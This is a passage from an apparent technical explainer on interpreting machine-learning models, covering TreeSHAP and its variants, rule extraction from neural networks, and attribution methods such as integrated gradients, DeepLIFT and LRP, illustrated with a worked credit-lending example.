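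Giving each variable a single number also hides interactions between variables. Income matters in tree A only for people with missed payments, but the Shapley values of −0.36 for missed payments and −0.14 for income don't show that. Lundberg and colleagues therefore define interaction values, which separate joint effects from individual ones. Here missed payments alone account for −0.30, income alone for −0.08, and the combination for the remaining −0.12, which the ordinary Shapley values split equally between the two variables.

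Li, Yu and Low (2026) prove in *TreeGrad-Ranker* that, when there are more than three variables, Shapley values cannot always show which of two sets of variables does more to raise the prediction. For some pairs of sets, no test based on Shapley values does better than a coin toss. This is because the explanation reduces the $2^n$ values of $v$ to $n$ values, so more information is lost as the number of variables $n$ grows.

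### How TreeSHAP avoids the subsets

The formula sums over every subset of the variables, and 100 variables have about $10^{30}$ subsets. TreeSHAP, an algorithm by Lundberg and colleagues, uses two facts about trees to compute the exact answer for a tree without listing the subsets.

First, each leaf can be treated separately, and only the variables on its path matter. For each of those variables, let $o$ be 1 if the applicant passes all the tests on it that lead to the leaf, and 0 otherwise. Let $z$ be the share of training records that take those branches, multiplied together if there are several. If the variable is known, the leaf's weight gets a factor of $o$, and if it is hidden, a factor of $z$. So

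$$v(S) = \sum_{\text{leaves}} \text{output} \times \prod_{j \in S} o_j \times \prod_{j \notin S} z_j$$

where the products run over the variables on the path to that leaf. *Fast TreeSHAP* (2021) states the consequence as a theorem: a variable's Shapley value depends only on paths that contain it, and on subsets of the variables along them.

Second, the fraction in the Shapley formula depends on how many variables are in $S$, but not on which ones. The algorithm can therefore keep one running total for each subset size. At depth 10, it keeps about ten totals instead of tracking 1,024 subsets separately.

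The procedure for one tree goes like this:

1. Start at the root with a list that contains only the empty subset, and go down both branches of every test, including those the applicant doesn't take.
2. On reaching a new variable, extend the list. Every existing subset either leaves the variable out, which multiplies its total by $z$, or includes it, which multiplies its total by $o$ and moves it up one size. The new totals also take in the Shapley weights.
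3. If the path has already tested the variable, first undo the earlier extension, then add the variable again with the combined values of $o$ and $z$.
4. At a leaf, take each variable on the path in turn. Undo its extension, add up what remains in the list, multiply by $(o - z)$ and by the leaf's output, and add the result to that variable's score.

Consider the applicant's own leaf in tree A, which has an output of 0.2. For missed payments, $o = 1$ and $z = 0.4$. For income, $o = 1$ and $z = 0.5$. To score missed payments, the algorithm removes them from the list, which leaves only income, hidden or known with equal weight: ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1 = 0.75. The leaf adds (1 − 0.4) × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.09 to the score for missed payments. All three leaves together give:

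| Leaf | Output | Added to missed payments | Added to income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 0.9 | −0.54 | 0 |
| Missed payments, income 35 or more | 0.6 | +0.09 | −0.21 |
| Missed payments, income below 35 | 0.2 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| Total | | −0.36 | −0.14 |

Most of the applicant's −0.36 comes from a leaf the applicant never reached. This makes sense because missed payments count against the applicant by ruling out the 0.9.

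Each leaf has at most $D$ variables to remove, where $D$ is the depth of the tree, and each removal runs through a list of about $D$ totals. For $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves each, the work grows as $O(TLD^2)$, compared with $O(TL2^n)$ for the direct sum. Lundberg and colleagues reported explaining a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 input variables in 0.08 seconds.

### The same outputs from a different tree

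The lender could have built a different tree, B, that gives every applicant the same output as tree A. Tree B tests income first and then, on both sides, missed payments. Of the 60 borrowers without missed payments, 50 earn 35 or more, as do 20 of the 40 others. On the high-income side, the leaf for borrowers without missed payments therefore holds 50 records and outputs 0.9, and the leaf for the others holds 20 and outputs 0.6. On the low-income side, the corresponding leaves hold 10 and 20 records and output 0.9 and 0.2.

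TreeSHAP gives different explanations for the two trees. In tree B, if only the income is known, TreeSHAP follows the low-income branch, where the average output is 13/30, or about 0.43. If only the missed payments are known, the average is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. Missed payments therefore get about −0.23 and income about −0.27. A lender that has to state its main reason for turning the applicant down would cite missed payments under tree A and low income under tree B.

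The difference comes from how TreeSHAP fills in hidden variables. When missed payments are known in tree A, the algorithm averages over the incomes of people who have missed payments, half of whom earn less than 35. When missed payments are known in tree B, it averages over the incomes of all borrowers, only 30 percent of whom earn less than 35. Which group it uses depends on which test comes first in the tree. If income and missed payments were unrelated, the two groups would have the same mix of incomes, and TreeSHAP would give both trees the same attributions.

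This also happens outside contrived examples. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) presents two trees that compute the same function and sort the data almost equally well by the usual measures, yet the top-ranked variable differed for a non-negligible share of cases. The researchers worked at Discover Financial Services, an American lender, and cited the duty to explain credit refusals as a motive. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives a pair of equivalent trees in which a variable counts in favour of the outcome in one tree and against it in the other.

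The values depend on the branch counts, which neither tree uses when it scores anyone, so deleting the counts would not change any prediction. This weakens one possible defence of the disagreement, that explanations from the inside should perhaps differ because the trees run their tests in a different order.

The interventional version of TreeSHAP uses a set of reference records instead of the counts. To hide a variable, it replaces the applicant's value with the value from each reference record in turn, runs the tree, and averages the outputs. With the 100 training records as the reference, both trees give an average output of 0.48 when only missed payments are known and 0.62 when only income is known.

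| Method | Missed payments | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree A | −0.36 | −0.14 |
| Path-dependent, tree B | −0.23 | −0.27 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.32 | −0.18 |

Filom and colleagues point out that interventional values depend only on the model's inputs and outputs and the choice of reference records. An outsider with the same records could therefore get the same values by querying the model enough times. Seeing the tree's structure only makes the calculation faster. The path-dependent version needs no reference records, but it does need the tree's tests, outputs and branch counts.

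Interventional values have a weakness too, because swapping in values from other records can create people who don't exist, such as someone with a low income and an enormous mortgage. The model's output for such a person may mean little. Li and colleagues therefore prefer the path-dependent version, as a convenient approximation to averaging over realistic cases only. Sarpong and Commey note that averaging over realistic cases gives the same result as the interventional average only when the input variables are independent.

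Path-dependent values aren't a dependable approximation, though, because Filom and colleagues show that they need not approach either kind of average, however much data there is. In the lender's case, averaging over realistic cases would give about −0.27 for missed payments and −0.23 for income, and neither tree produces those numbers. The interventional version seems safer for a lender that must give reasons, if the lender states the reference group. With path-dependent values, retraining could change the main reason given to an applicant without changing anyone's score.

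The choice is easier for symmetric trees, in which every test at a given level is the same. The program CatBoost builds trees of this kind. Tree B is symmetric, and its four leaf counts give how often each combination of income and missed payments occurs, which is all the interventional calculation requires. Tree A's counts don't show how many of the 60 borrowers without missed payments have high incomes. For symmetric trees, Filom and colleagues derived a formula that uses only numbers stored in the model, and a method that calculates the values for every leaf in advance and then looks them up.

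### Faster algorithms and rounding errors

TreeSHAP slows down as trees get deeper, and several groups have tried to remove the $D^2$ factor from its running time. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) treats the list of totals as the coefficients of a polynomial, which reduces the work to $O(LD)$ per tree. It gives the right answer in exact arithmetic, but Li and colleagues found that its numerical error could be up to $10^{15}$ times larger than that of their own method, TreeGrad-Shap. They traced this to a matrix that greatly magnifies rounding errors. Computers commonly round to about 16 significant digits, so an error that much larger than ordinary rounding could make the explanation useless.

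TreeGrad-Shap and Quadrature-TreeSHAP, which appeared within months of each other, avoid the problem in essentially the same way. Imagine revealing every other variable independently with probability $p$. On each path, the expected effect of then revealing variable $i$ is a product of simple factors, one for each other variable, and averaging it over all $p$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value. In tree A, the applicant's own leaf gives missed payments

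$$(1-0.4) \times 0.2 \times \int_0^1 \big[(1-p)\cdot 0.5 + p \cdot 1\big]\,dp = 0.09$$

which matches the table above. A standard technique called Gauss–Legendre quadrature finds such an average from a few well-chosen values of $p$. Half as many values as there are variables on the longest path, rounded up, is enough for an exact result. Wettenstein and colleagues found that eight values reached the limit of the computer's precision even for very deep trees, so the cost per node no longer grows with depth.

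On 12 XGBoost models, the method ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor, with a median of 3.84. The gain was small where TreeSHAP was already quick. For a model with 10,000 trees, the time to explain 1,000 cases fell from 51.8 to 5.6 seconds. The gain was larger for pairwise interactions, which the method computed 3.8 to 58 times as fast as TreeSHAP on the ten models where TreeSHAP finished within ten minutes.

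They also grew the trees in one model deeper and measured how far the sum of the contributions was from the correct total. TreeSHAP became unstable beyond depth 32 because it adds and subtracts large numbers that nearly cancel, leaving mostly rounding error. The new method stayed accurate. Most of their benchmark models were no more than 28 levels deep, so ordinary users may never encounter the problem. Those who do can detect it by checking the sum, although errors that offset each other would go unnoticed.

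XGBoost's developers have merged the new code for ordinary processors, so many users will get it without changing anything. The code still computes path-dependent values, which, as Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge, can differ between equivalent trees. Computing them faster or more precisely does not remove these differences.

*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of average for a wider range of models, including trees in the interventional version. The user sets the largest acceptable error, and the method calculates in advance how many values of $p$ are enough. The guarantee covers the error from using only a few values of $p$, but not the error from rounding or from having too few reference records.

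The interventional version is slow mainly because the original algorithm runs through every reference record for each case. Using a small sample of records gives noisy results, and quadrupling the number of records only halves the typical error. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, reduce the computation by recording, for each leaf, only which tests on the path a person passes, so that everyone with the same pattern can share one calculation. With 3 million cases, 5 million reference records and 127 input variables, their program took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 44 minutes for the best earlier method.

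Similar speedups are now available for global scores. *qshap* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide a boosted model's $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcome that the model accounts for, among the input variables. Each variable's score measures its contribution to the model's overall fit instead of to one prediction. *qshap* ran between 26.5 and 590.9 times as fast as the first program for the task.

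## Can a neural network's weights be turned into rules?

A path through a decision tree is already an if-then rule. A neural network contains only weighted sums, so someone has to derive the rules from it. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* dates the first such method to 1988 and counts 81 distinct methods up to 2023. Many of the decompositional methods start with a single unit.

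### Rules for one unit

Suppose a hidden unit in the lender's network has four yes/no inputs: whether the applicant has a steady job (weight 6.1), has savings (5.9), is an existing customer (6.0) and has a landline (0.2). The unit switches on if the weights of the "yes" answers add up to more than 10. Treating a unit as either on or off is a reasonable approximation for units with S-shaped activation functions whose activations end up close to 0 or 1 after training.

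KT, an algorithm by LiMin Fu, searches for combinations of inputs that are enough to switch a unit on. No single input reaches 10. Of the six possible pairs, three do: job and savings (12.0), job and existing customer (12.1), and savings and existing customer (11.9). Any larger combination that works already contains one of these pairs, so the search ends with three rules:

- If the applicant has a steady job and savings, the unit is on.
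- If the applicant has a steady job and is an existing customer, the unit is on.
- If the applicant has savings and is an existing customer, the unit is on.

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) describes KT as working backwards from the output, layer by layer, looking for rules that confirm or negate it. The size of the search is a problem because each additional input doubles the number of subsets, and *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (Hailesilassie, 2016) gives KT's computational complexity as exponential. Some programs reduce the search by limiting the number of conditions in a rule, or by trying only combinations that occur in the data.

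Even a fast search would leave too much to read. If a unit has ten equally weighted inputs and any five of them switch it on, the number of rules is

$$\binom{10}{5} = \frac{10!}{5!\,5!} = 252$$

With 20 inputs, any ten of which are enough, there are 184,756 rules. All of them express one simple idea, which the list hides.

Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, noticed that such lists often amount to "at least M of these N conditions hold", and designed a method that looks for rules of this form directly. It works as follows:

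1. Group the links into each unit by weight, and stop merging groups when none are closer than 0.25. Here 6.1, 5.9 and 6.0 form one group and 0.2 is on its own.
2. Replace every weight in a group with the group's average, here 6.0.
3. Remove any group that cannot affect whether the unit is on. The landline is irrelevant, because one other "yes" gives at most 6.2 with it, and two give 12 without it.
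4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the biases, to correct for the changes so far.
5. Write each unit as a rule, and remove the weights where possible. "6.0 times the number of yes answers exceeds 10" becomes "at least two of steady job, savings and existing customer".

The 252 rules likewise shrink to "at least 5 of these 10".

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two DNA tasks, recognising promoters and finding splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and those it cuts out. For promoters, they reduced a network of about 3,000 links to a short table of rules. Half of the table's rules for the two main DNA patterns were still weighted sums with a threshold, and they admit that the table is "somewhat murky".

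On new DNA sequences, the M-of-N rules were at least as accurate as the networks, while rules from the subset search were significantly less accurate. Towell and Shavlik suspect that the simplification removed some overfitting, which is when a network learns patterns from chance features of its training examples. If so, the rules would predict better but explain the networks less well, because they would leave out patterns that cause some of the networks' mistakes.

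These networks were also unusually easy to interpret. Towell and Shavlik had built them from biologists' existing rules, so most hidden units had a known meaning before training. They say that the method's assumptions don't hold for networks with an arbitrary starting configuration.

### Several layers

The rules for an output unit refer to hidden units, so they don't explain a prediction until each mention of a hidden unit is replaced with that unit's own rules. If an output rule requires two hidden units to be on and each has three rules, there are nine combinations. With five hidden units and 252 rules each, there are about a trillion.

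DeepRED, which Hailesilassie describes as possibly the first rule-extraction algorithm for deep networks, uses decision trees, so it doesn't need units to be simply on or off. It trains a tree to predict the network's answer from the activations in the last hidden layer. A rule from this tree might be "unit 3 is above 0.6 and unit 7 is at most 0.2". For each condition, it trains another tree on the activations one layer down, and it continues until every condition refers to an input variable. Then it merges the results, which again multiplies the number of rules. A rule with three conditions, each with four rules beneath it, becomes 64 rules, and the next layer multiplies that number further.

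*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduces an algorithm, ECLAIRE, that avoids this merge. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE trains a tree to predict the network's answer from that layer's activations. For each rule from that tree, it marks the training cases that satisfy all the rule's conditions, then trains one tree to predict those marks from the input variables. If each of ten rules needs four replacements, the result is 40 rules. ECLAIRE pools the rules from all layers and decides each case by majority vote. For $N$ training cases, $d$ hidden layers and at most $m$ units per layer, the running time grows as $O(dN^3m)$ instead of exponentially.

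*CGXplain* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) replaces the trees with column generation, a technique for optimisation problems that have too many options to list. It starts with a few candidate rules, finds the best combination, calculates which new rule would improve that combination, adds it to the candidates and repeats. The objective penalises every rule and condition as well as every error, so the rule sets stay short.

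CGXplain first learns rules from the network's outputs alone. For each hidden layer, it then uses the activations to learn rules that predict where the existing rules disagree with the network. It rewrites these new rules in terms of input variables and keeps only those that raise fidelity. If none do, the result is the original, pedagogical rule set.

In all three methods, the rule learners turn activations recorded on sample data into rules, and use the network's weights only indirectly.

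The table below gives fidelity, number of rules and running time. The CGXplain figures come from Hemker and colleagues, who published no running times for it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues produced the other figures on a 2016 laptop, using a version of DeepRED with a newer tree-growing program. The "outputs only" column shows a pedagogical baseline, a tree trained on the network's answers.

| Dataset | Outputs only | DeepRED | ECLAIRE | CGXplain |
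|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (artificial) | 53.0%, 1 rule, 0.2 s | 88.1%, 9,150 rules, 391 s | 91.4%, 87 rules, 4 s | 92.4%, 4 rules |
| Breast cancer, receptor status | 93.0%, 22 rules, 21 s | 92.3%, 4,141 rules, 329 s | 94.7%, 48 rules, 61 s | 94.7%, 6 rules |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 89.3%, 13 rules, 17 s | 89.3%, 599 rules, 523 s | 89.4%, 30 rules, 54 s | 89.6%, 7 rules |
| MAGIC (particle physics) | 85.4%, 58 rules, 3 s | 81.0%, 5,143 rules, 708 s | 87.4%, 396 rules, 58 s | 91.5%, 7 rules |
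| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 94.1%, 151 rules, 87 s | 86.4%, 263 rules, 3,983 s | 94.6%, 1,485 rules, 2,931 s | – |
| Letter recognition | 60.3%, 468 rules, 5 s | 4.1%, 16,203 rules, 2,849 s | 55.7%, 1,219 rules, 473 s | – |
| FICO (home credit) | – | – | – | 92.4%, 5 rules |

ECLAIRE is clearly better than DeepRED, but its advantage over the pedagogical tree is small on real data. On MiniBooNE, its fidelity is half a percentage point higher than the tree's, but it takes about 34 times as long to run and produces ten times as many rules. On letter recognition, it does worse than the tree, and DeepRED is barely better than guessing among 26 letters. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues think this is because, with so many classes, few training cases satisfy any one intermediate rule. When they let ECLAIRE learn from the input variables as well as the hidden layers, its fidelity rose to 64.7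 percent, so it still disagreed with the network on about a third of cases.

The one large gain is on XOR. Each case has ten random numbers between 0 and 1, and the answer is "yes" if exactly one of the first two is above 0.5. Neither of those numbers helps predict the answer on its own, so a program that grows a tree one test at a time finds no useful first test and stops. The hidden layers have already combined the two numbers, which makes the pattern easy for ECLAIRE to find. However, CGXplain's pedagogical version also reaches 92.4 percent on XOR without using the hidden layers. The tree failed because of how it searches, and a better search made access to those layers unnecessary for this task.

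### When the hidden layers help

Hemker and colleagues compared CGXplain with and without the hidden layers and concluded that decompositional extraction is worthwhile on harder tasks, while pedagogical extraction is enough for easy ones. Using the hidden layers did not improve fidelity on XOR, but it raised fidelity by 0.5 points for tumour type, 1.0 for receptor status, 1.1 for MAGIC and 1.3 for FICO, where the network itself is only slightly more than 70 percent accurate.

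The evidence for this pattern is weak, since it comes from five datasets and the gains don't follow difficulty exactly. In Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' tests, networks were 97.9 percent accurate on receptor status and 91.2 percent accurate on tumour type, but the hidden layers helped CGXplain more on receptor status, the easier task. The gains are also small, so someone with only the network's outputs would lose little fidelity on any of the five datasets.

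Even rules with high fidelity may use different input variables from the network, especially if the variables are correlated. Hemker and colleagues therefore compared the ranking of variables in each rule set with rankings from SHAP and LIME, two methods for scoring how much each input variable matters to a model. CGXplain's rules matched these rankings better than ECLAIRE's did on every dataset. Unlike ECLAIRE, CGXplain also returns the same rules every time it runs on the same network.

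### An exact conversion

A network with ReLU units can be turned into rules that always agree with it. Each ReLU unit outputs either zero or its weighted sum, so the whole network is one linear equation within any region of inputs where the same units are on.

Suppose the lender uses a tiny network with two hidden units and approves anyone whose score is above zero:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ \text{income} - 2 \cdot \text{debt}), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ \text{debt} - 10)$$

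$$\text{score} = h_1 - 4h_2$$

Two units have four possible on/off patterns, each with its own equation:

| Income above twice the debt? | Debt above 10? | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | income − 6 · debt + 40 | Approve if above zero |
| Yes | No | income − 2 · debt | Approve |
| No | Yes | 40 − 4 · debt | Refuse |
| No | No | 0 | Refuse |

This table is a decision tree whose tests can combine several variables. The applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 12 falls in the top row and scores 30 − 72 + 40 = −2. By the same equation, any income above 32 would have been enough with that debt.

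*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) automates the conversion with an algorithm called EC-DT, which goes through the network one layer at a time. For each on/off pattern, it sets the outgoing weights of the inactive units to zero and multiplies the remaining weights together, which expresses the next layer directly in terms of the input variables. It also deletes rules whose conditions contradict each other. The algorithm needs the network's weights but no sample data. On all 20 tasks tested, the rules agreed with the networks 100 percent of the time.

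The networks had only ten hidden units, in two layers of five. Ten units have up to 1,024 on/off patterns, but most were impossible, and on most tasks the average number of rules left ranged from about 10 to 110. For the two networks that steered a simulated sheepdog, the averages were 232 and 282.

Individual rules were hard to read even at this size. Nguyen and colleagues give one that identifies human skin in a photograph from the amounts of red, green and blue. It has 11 conditions, and a typical one is −0.47 · blue + 1.51 · green + 0.04 · red > −5.23. A pedagogical tree for the same task gives a rule with three conditions: blue above 92, green at most 157 and red above 231. This rule is easier to read, but such trees agreed with the networks on only about 92 percent of cases.

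Every extra unit can double the number of patterns. A ReLU network with 248 hidden units, the size of the one Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained on MiniBooNE, could have up to $2^{248}$ patterns, which is more than $10^{74}$. The actual number is lower because the conditions in many patterns contradict each other, but even a minute fraction would be far too many to read. Working out the equation for one applicant's region is still practical. This gives an exact local explanation, but it may stop applying after a small change in income.

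Lal and Mithal's algorithm, NN2Rules, produces exact rules for networks whose inputs are categories. They used networks with nine hidden units. For one trained on census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, NN2Rules produced 12,802 rules for the answer "yes". The training data contained only 1,793 distinct "yes" cases, so a list of those cases would have been much shorter. Lal and Mithal then kept only the 553 rules that applied to at least one training case, and these matched the network on 99.2 percent of test cases.

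The exact rules are most useful for studying a network's mistakes. On the census data, a pedagogical tree agreed with the network on 94.9 percent of all test cases but only 85.5 percent of those the network got wrong. On data about whether cars are acceptable to buyers, the tree agreed on 95.1 percent of all cases but only 38.5 percent of the errors, though judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 13 errors. A tree that learns from the training data tends to miss the unusual patterns behind such errors, while the full list of exact rules includes them. The comparison is weakened by the use of a simplified TREPAN tree that didn't generate extra queries. The shortened rule lists also lose much of the advantage. On nursery-school admissions, the shortened list matched only 53.1 percent of the network's errors, compared with 87.5 percent for the tree.

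### Concepts that no single unit represents

A deeper objection to unit-by-unit extraction is that it assumes each hidden unit corresponds to a meaningful concept. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* points out that networks usually spread each concept over many units, and each unit helps to represent many concepts. Suppose one unit is on for applicants who are young or self-employed, and another for those who are young or renting. Both are on for a young applicant, but neither stands for youth. A correct rule for either unit describes a mixture of traits, and a reader who gives the unit a simple label will misunderstand the network. Networks can even represent more concepts than they have units, which researchers call superposition.

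Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested how far this prevents rule extraction. For each hidden unit, they ranked the inputs by the size of their weights and tried M-of-N rules on the top-ranked ones. For a unit with $n$ inputs, this reduces the number of rules to search from exponential in $n$ to about $n^2$. They scored each rule by its error plus a penalty for complexity, and varied the penalty to see how much accuracy a simpler rule would lose. For one unit in a network that classifies pictures of clothing, the most accurate rule required 5 of 13 conditions to hold. Reducing it to a single condition raised the error about fivefold.

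Odense and d'Avila Garcez often found no rule that was both short and accurate in the inner layers of deep networks, and they concluded that rule extraction may be impossible as a general method for explaining a network's internal logic. In the final layer, however, rules that used as few as 3 of 128 units often reached over 99 percent accuracy. They therefore defend rule extraction as a way to explain parts of a network. This defence is only partial, because a rule about three hidden units is not much help to someone who doesn't know what those units represent.

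The objection applies less to ECLAIRE and CGXplain. Their intermediate rules can combine several units, and their final rules mention only input variables, so nobody has to label a unit. Exact conversion avoids labels too. But without labelled units, the rules don't show which concepts the network uses between its inputs and its answer. Like a pedagogical rule set, they describe the network's decisions, though with somewhat higher fidelity.

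Most of the methods in the 2023 review suit networks with no more than three hidden layers. For deep networks, the review recommends pedagogical methods or attribution methods, which mostly explain one prediction at a time.

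## How is a network's output traced back to its inputs?

Most attribution methods for deep networks start from the output and work back through the layers to give each input variable a share of the credit.

### The gradient, and where it fails

The simplest method uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input variable changes slightly. Software calculates it by working backwards from the output, multiplying by the weight on each connection and the slope of each unit's activation function, then adding up the results over all the routes to an input. A ReLU has a slope of 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. For an image classifier, the result is one number per pixel, and researchers call a picture of these numbers a saliency map.

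In a linear regression, the gradient for a variable is its coefficient. Multiplying the coefficient by the variable's value gives that variable's term in the equation, so "gradient × input" is a natural first way to divide a network's output among its inputs.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how it can fail with a network that has one input and one hidden unit:

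$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the hidden unit is off, so the gradient is 0 and $x$ gets no credit, even though $y$ would be 0 if $x$ were 0. The network is saturated, meaning small changes to the input no longer affect the output.

Removing inputs one at a time doesn't solve this. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a similar network whose output reaches its maximum once two inputs add up to 1. If both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 doesn't change the output, so each appears irrelevant.

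### Measuring from a baseline

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient over a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the saturated network, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. Multiplying the average gradient of ½ by the distance of 2 gives $x$ a credit of 1. In practice, software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

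DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, needs only one backward pass. It runs the network on both the baseline and the actual input and records how much each unit's activation changes. It then replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. In the saturated network, the weighted sum $1 - x$ goes from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0, so the ratio is ½, whereas the slope is 0 at the actual input. The credit for $x$ is again 1.

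The contributions in both methods add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, a property called completeness. As with regression, they depend on the comparison. The lender's small network from the previous section has

$$\text{score} = \max(0,\ \text{income} - 2 \cdot \text{debt}) - 4\max(0,\ \text{debt} - 10)$$

and gives the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 12 a score of −2. An average applicant, with an income of 40 and a debt of 10, scores 20. With that applicant as the baseline, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both attribute −10 to income and −12 to debt. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes +30 to income and −32 to debt, so a low income seems to count in the applicant's favour.

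Even with the same baseline, there can be more than one reasonable way to divide the credit among inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. DeepLIFT's basic rule also gives one input all the credit. Shrikumar and colleagues object that this hides the fact that both inputs matter, so they devised another rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately.

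Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy certain axioms. Other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proved four revised versions. Each version holds only within a limited class of methods, so a user still has to decide whether its axioms suit the purpose.

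### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides up the output itself. It starts by setting the output's relevance equal to its value. Each unit then passes its relevance $R_i$ back to the units $j$ that feed into it, in proportion to what each of them contributed to its weighted sum $z_i$:

$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{w_{ij}\, a_j}{z_i + \varepsilon}\, R_i$$

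The small number $\varepsilon$, which has the same sign as $z_i$, prevents division by zero. If there are no biases and $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the relevance in each layer adds up to the output, a property called conservation.

Take the network

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = 2h_1 - h_2$$

with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$. Then $h_1 = 3$, $h_2 = 1$ and $y = 6 - 1 = 5$.

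1. The output passes 6 to $h_1$ and −1 to $h_2$.
2. The sum in $h_1$ is 2 + 1, so $x_1$ gets two thirds of the 6, which is 4, and $x_2$ gets 2.
3. The sum in $h_2$ is 2 − 1, so $x_1$ gets 2 times −1, which is −2, and $x_2$ gets −1 times −1, which is 1.
4. In total, $x_1$ gets 4 − 2 = 2 and $x_2$ gets 2 + 1 = 3.

Gradient × input gives the same answer. With both units on, $y = 2(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = x_1 + 3x_2$, so the gradients are 1 and 3, and multiplying them by the inputs gives 2 and 3. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the original LRP rules are equivalent to gradient × input, apart from the stabilising $\varepsilon$ and a scaling factor.

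LRP and gradient × input differ when the activation function isn't a ReLU. LRP passes all of a unit's relevance back through the activation function, while the gradient multiplies by the slope, which is close to zero on the flat ends of an S-shaped curve. They also differ when LRP uses another rule, such as the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions and reduces noise in image models.

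Methods also differ in how they handle biases. In the lender's network, both methods give income 30 and debt −72. These sum to −42, which is 40 less than the score of −2. The missing 40 comes from the bias in the unit that computes debt − 10. A version of LRP that enforces conservation can assign this 40 to debt, the unit's only input, which makes debt's share −32.

LRP's basic rule doesn't solve the saturation problem either, although Sundararajan and colleagues group LRP with DeepLIFT as a method that avoids it. In $y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the hidden unit outputs 0, so the output's bias gets all the relevance and $x$ gets none.

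### Attention and normalisation

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain operations that LRP's rule doesn't cover. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys to get scores, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive attention weights that sum to 1. The result for that token is the weighted average of the values.

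LRP's rule assumes that the weights in a sum are fixed. Attention weights depend on the input, so a rule must specify how credit is divided between them and the values. Softmax adds another difficulty because it outputs $1/N$ for each of $N$ scores even when all the scores are zero, which acts like a bias. Normalisation layers divide activations by a measure of their overall size. Doubling all the activations therefore leaves the result almost unchanged, so gradient × input gives them almost no credit. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) puts this loss of credit at 99 percent.

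CP-LRP, an earlier version of LRP for transformers, treats the attention weights and the normalising divisor as constants, so all the relevance flows through the values. AttnLRP also holds the divisor constant, but it splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. The half assigned to the attention weights goes back through softmax to the queries and keys.

Achtibat and colleagues tested these methods by replacing tokens in order of relevance, once from the most relevant down and once from the least relevant up, and tracking the model's confidence. They scored each method by the area between the two resulting curves. For next-word prediction by LLaMA 2-7b on Wikipedia text, AttnLRP scored 10.93, CP-LRP 7.85, integrated gradients 4.05 and gradient × input 0.18. The second-highest score, 9.79, came from a method that combines gradients with attention weights.

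AttnLRP's advantage over CP-LRP depends heavily on the model. In question answering with Mixtral 8x7b, AttnLRP's top-ranked token was part of the correct answer 96 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for CP-LRP. With Flan-T5-XL, the figures were 94 and 91 percent.

In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) found the same with a grammatical test. In a sentence such as "the keys on the table are", the subject "keys" determines whether the verb is "is" or "are". The researchers used each method to explain the model's preference for one verb form in about 29,000 natural examples, and checked whether the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. The table shows how often it was, as a percentage of the cases the model predicted correctly. ALTI-Logit is a related method that treats attention weights as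 constants and does not trace credit back through the feed-forward layers that follow attention.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 88.4 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 68.8 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 86.7 | 69.0 |
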